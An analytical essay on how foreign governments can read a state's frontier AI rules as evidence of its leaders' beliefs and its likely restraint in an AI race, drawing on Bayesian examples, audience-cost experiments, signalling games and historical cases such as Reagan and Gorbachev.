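| Drafts | Each institution publishes its position, and papers leak within days | Some drafts and the final text, with little in between |
| Company requests | Public statements, press reports and lobbying records, all incomplete | Mostly hidden |
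| Leaders' words | Frequent and often blunt | Edited texts that officials then repeat |
| Disagreement | Ministers and members attack each other by name | Inferred from changes between drafts |
| Enforcement | Formal requests, and companies that complain about them | Known mainly for content rules |

The European evidence also has faults, because Parliament and the Council negotiate in private and much of what is known about November 2023 comes from people who wanted the duties to survive. Zenner and Benifei were participants and had a reason to describe the three governments as the obstacle. But Macron and Mensch gave their side in public, so readers can compare the two accounts.

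The texts of China's rules are reliable evidence of what companies must do, but they reveal little about why the rules were made. News about future rules is even weaker evidence. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated summary of foreign press accounts, reports that the planned safety standards respond partly to fears of AI escaping human control. Officials have not provided a draft or a date.

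If the standards appear, whether they are compulsory will matter more than how long they are. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a concerned leadership would make tests for loss of control compulsory, despite the cost to its companies, and an 8% chance that an unconcerned one would. A compulsory test would then raise the estimated probability that the leadership is concerned from 30% to about 68%. A voluntary standard would lower it to about 22%. Having no standard would lower it by the same amount, unless the leadership was still deciding. The higher figure would be justified only if Beijing enforced the test, and the first sign of enforcement visible abroad might be a Chinese company postponing a promising model without saying why.

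## What a rule predicts about the state's conduct in a race

A government that wants to know whether the United States would hold back in an AI race may not need to know what the president believes. If voters, donors and the party all insist on restraint, they could hold back a president who doesn't fear AI. A rule that a president signed under pressure is poor evidence of belief, but it might be good evidence about conduct, because it shows that the pressure exists and that the president gives in to it.

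### Two presidents with the same forecast

Some invented numbers show how far this argument goes. Suppose a concerned leader would practise restraint with probability 0.8, since a few would race anyway for fear of what the rival might build. Suppose an unconcerned leader would practise it with probability *h*, the chance that domestic pressure holds such a leader back. Then

chance of restraint = 0.8 × chance the leader is concerned + *h* × chance the leader is not

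Suppose a president signed a frontier AI rule because everyone demanded it. In the earlier example, this left the estimated chance that the president was concerned at 34%. If the same pressure would work fairly well in a race, *h*, the chance that an unconcerned president shows restraint, might be 0.5. The overall chance of restraint is then 0.8 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.66, or about 60%.

The unpressured president signed a rule nobody was asking for, which raised the estimate of concern to 72%. But if this president is unconcerned, little at home would prevent a race, so *h* might be 0.1. The chance of restraint is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.28, which is also about 60%.

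A rival that has to decide today can treat the two presidents alike. In Roussel and colleagues' stag hunt, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that the other side will pause is above about 48%. The chance is above that threshold under both presidents, but for different reasons, which start to matter when circumstances change.

| Circumstances | Pressured president | Unpressured president |
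|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 60% | 60% |
| A new leader of unknown views takes over (30% likely to be concerned) | 59% | 31% |
| A crisis cuts *h* to 0.1 | 34% | 60% |
| Both happen | 31% | 31% |

Restraint that comes from voters hardly depends on who is president, while restraint that comes from the president's own fear can end overnight with an election. But a crisis may silence voters and leave the president just as afraid, in which case restraint based on the president's fear is more likely to last.

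A race could last for years, so the rival has to allow for such changes in advance. If there is an even chance that a new leader will take over before the decisive moment, the forecast for the unpressured president's country falls to about 46%. If there is an even chance of a crisis, the forecast for the pressured president's country falls to about 47%. Both figures are just below the 48% needed to justify pausing, so an analyst who reported only today's 60% would have given the wrong advice in either case.

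The formula also shows that learning more about a leader's beliefs is more useful when *h* is low. Raising the estimate of concern by ten points adds three points to the chance of restraint if *h* is 0.5, and seven if *h* is 0.1. If *h* were 0.8, pressure would restrain unconcerned leaders as reliably as fear restrains concerned ones, and beliefs would make no difference to the chance of restraint.

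The earlier calculations put the chance that a president like Trump is concerned at roughly 25%. For such a president, *h* matters more than belief. The chance of restraint is about 28% if *h* is 0.1 and 58% if it is 0.5. Raising the estimate of concern to 50%, with *h* still at 0.1, would raise the chance of restraint only to 45%.

An analyst can't choose the two inputs separately, though. If unconcerned politicians seldom give in to voters, as the studies of Congress suggest, a signature under pressure is better evidence of concern. The earlier example put that estimate at 58%. But the same resistance to voters would make *h* low in a race. With *h* at 0.1, the chance of restraint is about 51%, less than the 60% for the pressured president.

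The figure of 0.8 can also change, because leaders who fear AI, like those in *The Manhattan Trap*, may still race if they expect the rival to. Suppose the rival destroys trust, for example by starting a secret project, and a concerned leader's chance of holding back drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The forecast then falls to 32% for the unpressured president but only to 47% for the pressured one. So even if a leader's fear of AI would survive a crisis at home, a rival that relies on it must also avoid looking ready to cheat.

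### Would voters hold a leader back?

Setting *h* at 0.5 assumes that people who wanted an AI law at home would also try to stop their president from racing China, and would succeed half the time. That is a lot to assume, because the 55% of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos in September 2026 that it would be good to slow AI development may include many who would change their minds if China carried on. Researchers could measure this by asking one group about slowing down together with China and another about slowing down alone, and telling both groups which country was ahead. The results would still only show what voters want, and *h* also depends on whether the president listens.

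Pressure also applies to particular subjects. Parents who demand limits on children's chatbots have no reason to notice a military research project, so a president can satisfy them and still race. Yoder gives a similar example from the South China Sea, where China might be seeking natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or a piece of its national identity. The United States cares a lot about some of these aims and little about others, so it can't tell from China's conduct there how China would act on the issues that matter most to Washington. A government that gives way to voters on one kind of AI may be just as hard to predict on another.

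Voters can also push in the other direction. Yoder notes that publics generally value a national reputation for resolve and are more likely to punish a leader for making concessions than for showing strength. In a race, the president may hear from people who fear AI and people who fear losing to China, including some who fear both.

An unconcerned president might still keep a public promise to limit AI to avoid audience costs, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2015 experiment by Levy and colleagues, Americans disapproved more of a president who had promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Quek found in 2017 that people also punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. But Makito Takei and Philip Paolino did not find the effect when they repeated the Levy experiment in 2023. Yoder adds that the original experiments resembled a short crisis in which the promise accompanies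 a threat, whereas a promise to hold back on AI would have to last for years and perhaps bind several presidents.

Foreigners might punish a broken promise even if voters at home did not. Takei tested this in May 2024 with 1,515 American adults. Each read about an imaginary future in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment, to a "peaceful rise" for China or to military restraint for Japan. All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how likely they were to believe that country's future commitments.

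| Country that built up its forces | Fall in average rating when participants learned of the broken commitment | Fall in the share who would probably believe its future commitments |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.40 points | 18 percentage points |
| Japan | 0.16 points | 5 percentage points (not statistically significant) |

Every participant in Takei's study read about a build-up, so the difference comes from the broken commitment and not from the aggressive behaviour itself. Takei also asked about support for the change in policy, willingness to work with the country's government, and trust in its government and citizens. However, only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China did not lose more than Japan on them. People apparently believed the country less but were still prepared to deal with it.

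Participants forgave an ally more readily than a rival. If people in allied countries think as these Americans did, they would mostly excuse an American president who broke a promise of restraint on AI, particularly if they thought an American lead would protect them. People in China would be much less forgiving, but a president who had decided to race China would probably have accepted that already. Yoder argues that allies can punish a broken assurance only if they matter to the state that broke it, can credibly threaten to leave, and dislike the change of policy. Few American allies meet all three conditions.

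In a crisis, voters may stop trying to restrain the president. In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller described how Americans usually rally round the flag when a sudden international event directly involves their president. Gallup put George W. Bush's approval at 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at 90% about two weeks later. A president with that much support could ignore campaigners for AI safety for some time.

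But not every AI crisis would have this effect. A Chinese cyberattack that shut down American hospitals would be sudden and would have an obvious enemy. A slightly better model from a Chinese company would frighten specialists, but most voters might not hear of it. If an American AI system caused the disaster, voters would probably demand more restraint, and *h* would rise. An analyst should therefore consider which kind of crisis is likely before cutting *h* to 0.1. People who approve of a president in an emergency also do not necessarily support every policy that follows.

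Voters also can't punish a president for military projects they don't know about. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how American law lets a president keep such projects secret from the public and most of Congress. New weapons developed through advanced AI would probably fall under special access programmes, which protect the Defense Department's most sensitive secrets. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting on such a programme and inform only the leaders of a few committees and some of their staff. In "extraordinary circumstances", a president can tell only eight members of Congress about a covert action abroad, and can keep the wider intelligence committees uninformed beyond 180 days by giving notice that the circumstances continue.

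Presidents have also openly bypassed Congress. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report the use of force within 48 hours and normally to end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. The first Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

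These examples concern weapons and the use of force. A crash programme to build superintelligence would be harder to hide, because it would need enormous data centres and many engineers, some of whom would talk. Still, a president could probably keep the purpose of a large training run secret for months, and in a close race that might be long enough.

Leaders who face no free elections are not necessarily freer to race. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that scholars underestimate how much leaders outside democracies can also suffer for backing down in a crisis. Senior party members or generals who can remove a leader may judge him more strictly than voters who think about foreign policy only at elections. But Weeks was studying threats, and an elite that punishes a leader for looking weak would be more likely to push for a race than to prevent one. For China, *h* depends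 on what a few senior officials want, and outsiders know less about those officials than about American voters.

For an unconcerned American president who believes China is racing, *h* is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.5. The experiments give little reason to expect voters to punish a president heavily for abandoning restraint, many voters would reward toughness, and a president could hide much of what was happening. This estimate could be badly wrong, because none of the experiments asked about AI, and voters who fear a technology itself may behave differently from voters who fear a foreign army. Still, a foreign government would take a considerable risk by relying on American voters to stop an unconcerned president.

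### Can outsiders judge intentions at all?

If domestic pressure is unreliable in a race, the rival has to go back to judging what the leader intends. International relations scholars have argued for decades about whether anyone can know a leader's intentions.

Andrew Kydd, one of the optimists, argued in 1997 that open domestic politics can reveal a state's motives, since foreigners can watch its politicians, parties and interest groups argue about what they want. Leaders can also give themselves more to lose from aggression by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology. According to Yoder, Kydd later wrote that cooperative signals that can separate friendly states from hostile ones "will always be available". He thought that if reassurance fails, the natural conclusion is that at least one side was hostile.

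The public disputes over the California and New York laws give this view some support. However, they revealed far more about legislators and companies than about the president, and nothing about what a president would order in an emergency.

Rosato (2014) argues the opposite in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015), a policy brief Rosato based on the article, gives the reasons. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Democratic leaders can escape public control because they have better information, a reputation for expertise and legal authority over security. A state that seeks only security may still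 decide that eliminating its rivals is the safest course.

The same brief argues that intentions can change even after outsiders have judged them correctly. New leaders bring new ideas, and existing ones reconsider when the balance of power or the technology changes. Past actions are a good guide only if the leader, the leader's goals, the domestic situation and the international environment all stay the same. A change in any of these is a reason to revise a forecast based on an AI rule. For instance, a forecast based on Trump's accord already needs revising, because his party is about to lose control of Congress.

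*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) replied to Rosato's article in the journal that had published it. The general case for optimism is that an observer doesn't have to rely on any single piece of evidence. *Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's *Intentions in great power politics* (2021), discusses the argument that several clues can together be dependable even if each is only slightly informative. This is true if the clues are independent. Three independent clues with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the estimated probability of concern from 30% to about 77%. But evidence about AI policy is often not independent, as the copied state laws showed.

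A better reply to Rosato is that rivals don't need certainty. Rosato had earlier criticised the theory that democracies rarely fight each other, partly by citing democracies that had behaved contrary to the theory. Critics answered that such theories make claims about probability, which a few counterexamples can't refute. Similarly, a rival deciding whether to pause needs to judge only whether the chance that the American president will hold back is above a threshold such as 48%. Evidence that raises the estimate from 31% to 60% could change that decision even though much doubt remains.

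Rosato is right that leaders can escape domestic constraints and that their intentions change, but this does not make competition inevitable. The 2015 brief calls great-power conflict in Asia "destiny", which is much stronger than the argument supports. Yoder takes the more moderate position that reassurance is harder than making a threat believable but still possible under some conditions. In formal models he cites, signals can carry enough information to prevent all-out preventive war between states with compatible aims, even when the balance of power is shifting, but they do not prevent every costly conflict short of war.

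### When one side pulls ahead

An AI race could change the balance of power quickly, which makes present conduct a worse guide to future conduct. Weak states often cooperate because they have to, and Yoder adds that a rising state with hostile aims has a further reason to cooperate, because open hostility would lead others to contain it before it became strong. In the early 2000s China mostly cooperated with institutions led by the United States, but some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same, so they could not tell from its cooperation whether its aims were hostile.

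Yoder writes about pressure from other states, but pressure from voters could fade in the same way. A president who limits AI when the two sides are level gives up an uncertain chance of getting ahead. If American laboratories were a few months from a decisive lead, the president would give up much more, and many voters who once favoured caution might want the lead. A value of *h* measured in a quiet year may not apply then.

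Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They consider a scenario in which the United States has AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way against every other state indefinitely. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would not use this advantage to threaten another country's survival, which is a narrower sense than slowing down or sharing control. If rivals doubted this restraint, they might attack first to prevent the United States from gaining the advantage.

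A hostile United States would be just as willing as a restrained one to send most costly signals. In the paper's models, sunk costs can't distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one, because the aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an attack while it finishes the project, so it would accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. A penalty for breaking a promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as everything the aggressive state expects to gain from domination. The compliance costs of a domestic AI rule are tiny by comparison.

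Even perfect knowledge of a leader's present beliefs might not be enough, because of what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A state's "type" is how much its decision-makers would want to exploit a decisive advantage, and this can change when new people take office or when power changes the people already there. In their model, the rival knows that the state is restrained now but thinks it will turn aggressive with probability *p*. The rival holds off from attacking only if

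*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

where *c* is what a preventive war would cost it and *V* is what it would lose if the other state exploited its advantage. If the loss would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival would attack once it put the chance of a change above 10%. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, so a cautious government in Beijing could easily arrive at a higher figure than that.

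The threshold is so low because the rival in the model is certain that the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest stress that real governments would doubt whether such an advantage is technically possible, and whether the United States would get it or want to exploit it. If Beijing saw only a one-in-four chance that the United States would obtain the advantage, the threshold in this example would rise from 10% to 40%. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack.

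Several of the measures the paper suggests would work without changing anyone's estimate of what the president believes. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. More speculatively, the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. Regular diplomacy would help when leaders change, since each new administration could repeat the assurances and rivals could see whether the tone had changed.

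Yoder suggests two ways the worried state can find out more. It can oppose the rising state a little, whatever that state does, which makes pretending to be friendly less rewarding. It can also withdraw from a region and see how the rising state behaves without the constraint. An analyst studying AI policy can look for times when pressure disappears on its own, such as the months after an election or after newspapers have lost interest in an accident. If the government keeps enforcing the rule then, belief or bureaucratic habit must partly explain why. If it stops, pressure was probably the reason it had enforced the rule.

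### Rules for companies and the conduct of the state

Most frontier AI rules apply to companies, but the state may decide whether to race. The California and New York laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act does not cover military systems. A president could obey all of these rules and still order the armed forces to build the most powerful model they could.

A rule for companies can still slow a state that depends on them. American companies currently have the motive and the ability to build the most advanced models. If a law made them pause, the government would have to wait too or start its own project. But a rule can also help the state race. Early government access to models with hacking abilities, as in Trump's order of June 2026, might improve safety and would certainly help the security agencies. A rival therefore has to work out who would end up with more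 capability once everyone had complied.

Foreign governments may see little difference between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. Observers who think this way might give Washington too much credit for a rule that restrains companies, by assuming that it also restrains the army. They might also treat a private laboratory's progress as a government plan.

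The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the risk of the first of these mistakes. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, for national security work. Anthropic later sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

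Courts have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

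Four days after the appeals court ruled, Trump signed his accord on audits and controls with six leading developers, including Anthropic. The court case shows that the same government would not let one of those developers limit how the armed forces used its product, which an analyst would not have learned from the accord alone.

The dispute reveals little about whether Trump is concerned about AI. A president who feared a catastrophe might also refuse to let a contractor decide how the military operates, because he thinks elected leaders should make such decisions. The dispute was also about weapons and surveillance rather than the speed of development. It is better evidence about *h*. Companies might be one of the pressures that could hold back an unconcerned president, but the government has shown that it will punish a company for trying, and so far one appeals court has let it.

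The ruling also makes one of Patell and Guest's proposals less convincing. They suggest that American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how a developer intends its models to behave. A model trained on such a document might refuse to help attack another country. But Beijing would be unwise to rely on such limits. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training, and if the government regards a developer's influence over its own models as a security risk, it has a reason to want models without these limits.

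A rule that bound the state itself would be much better evidence of how the state would act. Suppose Congress prohibited the armed forces and intelligence agencies from training a model above some level of capability without a vote in both houses. Even if the president signed the law reluctantly and did not believe the case for it, Beijing could raise its estimate of *h*, because a president who wanted to race would have to persuade Congress, break the law or hide the project. Beijing would also want a way to check for hidden projects, since a president willing to break the law would have strong reason to conceal it.

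## How foreign governments read and misread such evidence

If an American president signed an AI rule that everyone wanted, a careful analyst in Beijing would infer little about the president's beliefs. But experiments and diplomatic archives suggest that real observers often read too much into such acts or dismiss them entirely, depending partly on what they already think of the other side.

### Seeing belief where there was pressure

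Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba and told them that another student had written it in a political science exam. The essay either defended or criticised Castro, and the exam question they were shown either let the writer choose a side or required the one taken. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for).

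| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The two scores in the second row would have been about equal if readers had ignored the essays that the exam question dictated. Readers made some allowance for the instructions, but half of the gap remained. They disagreed most about the writer who had to defend Castro. The variance of their estimates was 148 in that group and no more than 18 in the others, because some readers took the essay at face value and others dismissed it almost entirely. Foreign analysts may split in the same way over a surprising AI rule that a leader had little choice about signing.

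It can be rational to infer something about a writer's beliefs from an essay arguing an assigned position. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, points out that such an essay reveals nothing only if the instructor assigned the sides without regard to what the writers believed and the instructions were equally compelling for writers of every opinion. Neither condition is safe to assume for presidents, because voters choose them partly for their views and some presidents resist pressure better than others.

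Jennings modelled readers who expect a writer to compromise between the writer's own attitude *a* and the requested position *p*. The expected essay is

*a*(1 − *s*) + *ps*

where *s* is the strength of the pressure, from 0 for none to 1 for irresistible. In new data from 127 students, the model came close to their actual judgements when *s* was 0.75. The students were apparently reasoning consistently from a belief that the writers had some freedom. But that belief was probably wrong, because in earlier studies that Jennings cites, readers' estimates matched the forced essays better than they matched the attitudes the writers reported. Similarly, a foreign analyst may reason well from a poor estimate of how easily a president can refuse to sign.

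The model also shows how half-hearted compliance can make a writer seem opposed to the assigned position. On a scale from −4 to 4, suppose the instructor asks for a position of 2 and the essay comes out at 1. If the pressure was weak (*s* = 0.25), a reader should put the writer's attitude at about 0.6, mildly in favour. If it was strong (*s* = 0.75), the estimate falls to about −0.7, because only an opponent would have complied so little under that much pressure. Jones and Harris found the same pattern when writers who were told to take a side wrote a balanced essay instead, and readers concluded that they opposed that side. A foreign reader could similarly conclude that Governor Hochul opposed the popular RAISE Act, because she weakened it before signing it.

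Governments also misjudge how many people were behind an act. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that they tend to see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are, and so mistake accidents and bureaucratic quarrels for parts of a plan. An observer with this bias could mistake Scott Wiener's two years of work on California's bills for a decision by Washington. The Chinese military researchers who saw a Google program's skill at Go as American state power may have made the same kind of mistake. Psychologists have found that people similarly tend to assume a group's decision reflects what its members want, even when information suggests otherwise. This assumption could lead a reader in Beijing to infer from one state's law that Americans in general fear losing control of AI.

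### Seeing pressure where there was belief

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War, the political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued that observers judging an adversary make a different mistake, explaining its unwelcome acts by its character and its welcome acts by its circumstances. If it backs down, for example, they think it had no choice. A rival government that reasoned this way would attribute an American safety rule to pressure from voters and lobbyists, and the rule's repeal to what American leaders really want.

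This habit can make distrust grow even when the evidence is balanced. Suppose a president adopts a rule that deserves a likelihood ratio of 2, then repeals it, which deserves a ratio of 0.5. Together, the two acts should leave an estimate of 30% unchanged. An observer who gives the rule a ratio of only 1.1 and the repeal a ratio of 0.3 will end up at about 12%, and at about 4% after a second rule and a second repeal.

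The mistake in the Castro experiment is most likely when observers are not hostile to the leader and can see the rule but not the bargaining behind it. Allied governments, foreign journalists and diplomats who hope for an agreement may all give the leader too much credit. Mercer's mistake is more likely among officials who already regard the other state as an enemy and want it to slow down. When a rival does something unwelcome, both tendencies lead observers to attribute it to the rival's beliefs, so Beijing may have taken Trump's repeal of Biden's order as stronger evidence of his beliefs than it was.

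Beijing might not welcome every safety rule, however. If its officials saw early government access to models with hacking abilities as a way to arm American agencies, then by Mercer's argument they would take the order as a sign of hostile intent rather than the result of pressure.

### What leaders and intelligence services relied on

In the 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judged their adversaries' intentions in three cases. In each case, leaders relied on different evidence than their intelligence services did.

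| Case | Leaders and their advisers | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
| Britain on Nazi Germany, 1934–39 | German actions, Hitler's promises and impressions from meeting him | The size and pace of German rearmament |
| The Carter administration on the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions abroad, which advisers interpreted differently | Soviet weapons and the military balance |
| The Reagan administration on the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Gorbachev's actions and impressions from meeting him | Soviet weapons and the military balance |

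Theories of costly signalling imply that observers should ignore statements that are easy to make and respond to acts that require sacrifice. The leaders in these cases responded to some such acts but disagreed about which mattered, and they gave a lot of weight to vivid experiences that had required no sacrifice from the other side. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter said it had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and felt personally deceived. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, considered the invasion an aberration.

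Intelligence services spent years learning to count weapons, and they inferred intentions from what they could count. An agency that studied AI this way would track chips, data centres and test scores. It might notice a frontier AI rule only if the rule changed one of those numbers, so it might have little to report about a law on audits or whistleblowers.

Yarhi-Milo expects hawks, who start out more suspicious of the adversary, to dismiss even costly reassurance. They may call it a deception, or say that it merely reflects the adversary's economic or domestic political interests. The American cases suggest that the second explanation will often be correct for AI rules, so a hawk may be right about a particular rule for a poor reason. An analyst can test the hawk's reasoning by checking whether the hawk looks equally hard for domestic pressure when the adversary does something threatening.

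### Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger on Gorbachev

In 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Late in 1985, after meeting Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva, Reagan still thought the new leader was committed to traditional Soviet goals. Secretary of State George Shultz was less hawkish than Reagan, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was more hawkish.

In 1987 Gorbachev accepted an American proposal on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that required the Soviet Union to cut more than the United States. That September his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Shultz privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and Shultz believed him. Gorbachev announced the withdrawal in February 1988. Reagan and Shultz took it to mean that Moscow had given up the principle of never letting go of a country it controlled.

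Gorbachev then proposed reforms at home, including competitive elections with secret ballots, term limits and an independent judiciary. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador, called them "nothing short of revolutionary in the Soviet context". The reforms persuaded many in the administration that the change was real, although they placed no direct limit on Soviet foreign policy. This is probably the closest example in the archives of one government reading another's domestic rules as evidence of its intentions. The Americans also had other evidence to compare the reforms with, such as the missile treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

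Reagan also relied on his own impressions. He met Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and he was impressed when some received exit permits, though the Soviet government gave up very little by issuing them. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said his "evil empire" remark belonged to "another time, another era".

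Weinberger acknowledged that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the treaty he had wanted for seven years, but denied that this or the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims. In 2002 he still described Gorbachev as a committed communist. The intelligence agencies, also slower than Reagan to change their view, attributed Gorbachev's cooperation to economic weakness and a wish to slow American weapons programmes. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Even five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, an American estimate warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

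Economic weakness may well have been one of Gorbachev's reasons, so it was reasonable for the agencies to mention it. They may have been wrong to treat it as a complete explanation while he kept making concessions. Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish which observers were right. Reagan's confidence in personal meetings seems wise in hindsight, but Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in 1938 and came away believing he would keep his word. An American president who leaves a summit convinced that Xi fears AI could be right, as Reagan seems to have been, or wrong, as Chamberlain was.

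All the observers in the study were from Western democracies, because the records of other governments are too thin. The study therefore offers only indirect evidence of how Chinese leaders would interpret an American law.

### Who accepts reassurance

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to test how Americans interpret reassurance. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals polarised opinion.

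This kind of polarisation goes beyond the effect of different starting points. Suppose a dove puts the chance that a rival leader is concerned about AI at 60% and a hawk puts it at 20%. If both think a concerned leader is three times as likely as an unconcerned one to adopt a new rule, its adoption moves them to 82% and 43%, about as far apart as before. If the hawk instead thinks a concerned leader is only 1.1 times as likely to adopt it, the hawk moves only to 22%, and the gap grows from 40 points to 60.

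The hawk could have a good reason for the lower ratio, such as knowing that the rule's sponsors had bought the leader's support, so polarisation alone doesn't prove bias. Laboratory games test for bias more cleanly because the experimenter knows what each player wants and can tell everyone the odds.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) used such a game to test Andrew Kydd's optimistic model of reassurance. Two players meet twice, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. Benign players do best if both cooperate, while hostile players do best by exploiting a partner who cooperates. The first meeting is a trial, with different stakes from the second. If the trial stakes are too low, hostile players will cooperate to win trust, and if they are too high, benign players will be afraid to cooperate. Kydd showed that, for rational players, there are always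 stakes in between at which only benign players cooperate, however little trust there is at the start.

The 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played for money. Before each game they learned the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The trial stakes ranged from a fifth of the later stakes to double them.

Cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made less than 60% of cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Since about half of all players were benign, they were roughly 1.5 times as likely as the others to cooperate at the lowest stakes and 5.5 times as likely at the highest. Pairs of benign players also cooperated most often in the second round when the trial stakes had been moderate, as Kydd predicted.

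But they cooperated far less than his model implies. For 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, it predicts that every benign pair will cooperate in the second round. Even with the best stakes, just over 40% of benign pairs did, and 54% did when initial trust was also high. When initial trust was low, between 60% and 80% failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes.

Some players were too suspicious. Benign players refused to cooperate in the first round 43% of the time when cooperating would have earned them more on average. With high trust and trial stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating was worth an average of $0.91 and refusing $0.65. Players who refused raised their estimates less after seeing a partner cooperate, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had cooperated.

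Officials may play better than students, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge. But their task is harder, because a suspicious official can explain away a friendly move as a response to voters, donors or parliament, none of which were in the game. If the results apply to AI, a rule that requires only paperwork resembles a trial whose stakes are too low, and a long unilateral pause resembles one whose stakes are too high. Compulsory outside tests that can delay a model by some weeks might fall in the useful range.

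### When a warning looks like a tactic

A rival may also suspect that a government has exaggerated the danger behind a rule. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting serious risks. Each must decide whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory could gain from frightening its competitor into slowing down, so the competitor may suspect it of exaggerating the risk.

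The model produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's behaviour depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Laboratories that fear losing their place in the race set their risk threshold for acting so high that even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. A laboratory that discloses only its most alarming results makes this worse by undermining trust in all the evidence it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

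Even a verified safety warning may lead a rival to speed up. In a related model, Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), the rival fully accepts the warning but also infers that the laboratory must be well advanced to have found the danger. Ding's example is Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

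A numerical example from the model shows how this can go wrong. It assumes that 60% of laboratories that find a danger are far ahead, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks the sender is at least 50% likely to be far ahead. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that is far ahead loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. When warning others is worth 1 to the laboratory, before the cost of preparing the report, the rival speeds up after 25% of warnings. If a government subsidy raises that value to 2, the number of warnings doubles, but the rival speeds up after 50% of them. The rival's estimate of the chance that the sender is far ahead stays at 50% in both cases, so an outsider who tracked only the quality of the warnings would not notice the faster race.

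Ding finds that voluntary warnings lower the expected risk of an accident, even with a faster rival, if the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of a shared accident. If there are outside rewards, warnings may not lower the risk.

An AI rule can reveal that officials take a danger seriously and also that their country's models have become dangerous. Trump's June 2026 order on models with hacking abilities probably revealed both. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model competition between states and find that states compete less when they learn their capabilities are far apart, but drastically cut safety to win when they learn they are close. Public information is still less risky than private information in their model, but rules that make test results public could be dangerous when two countries draw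 level.

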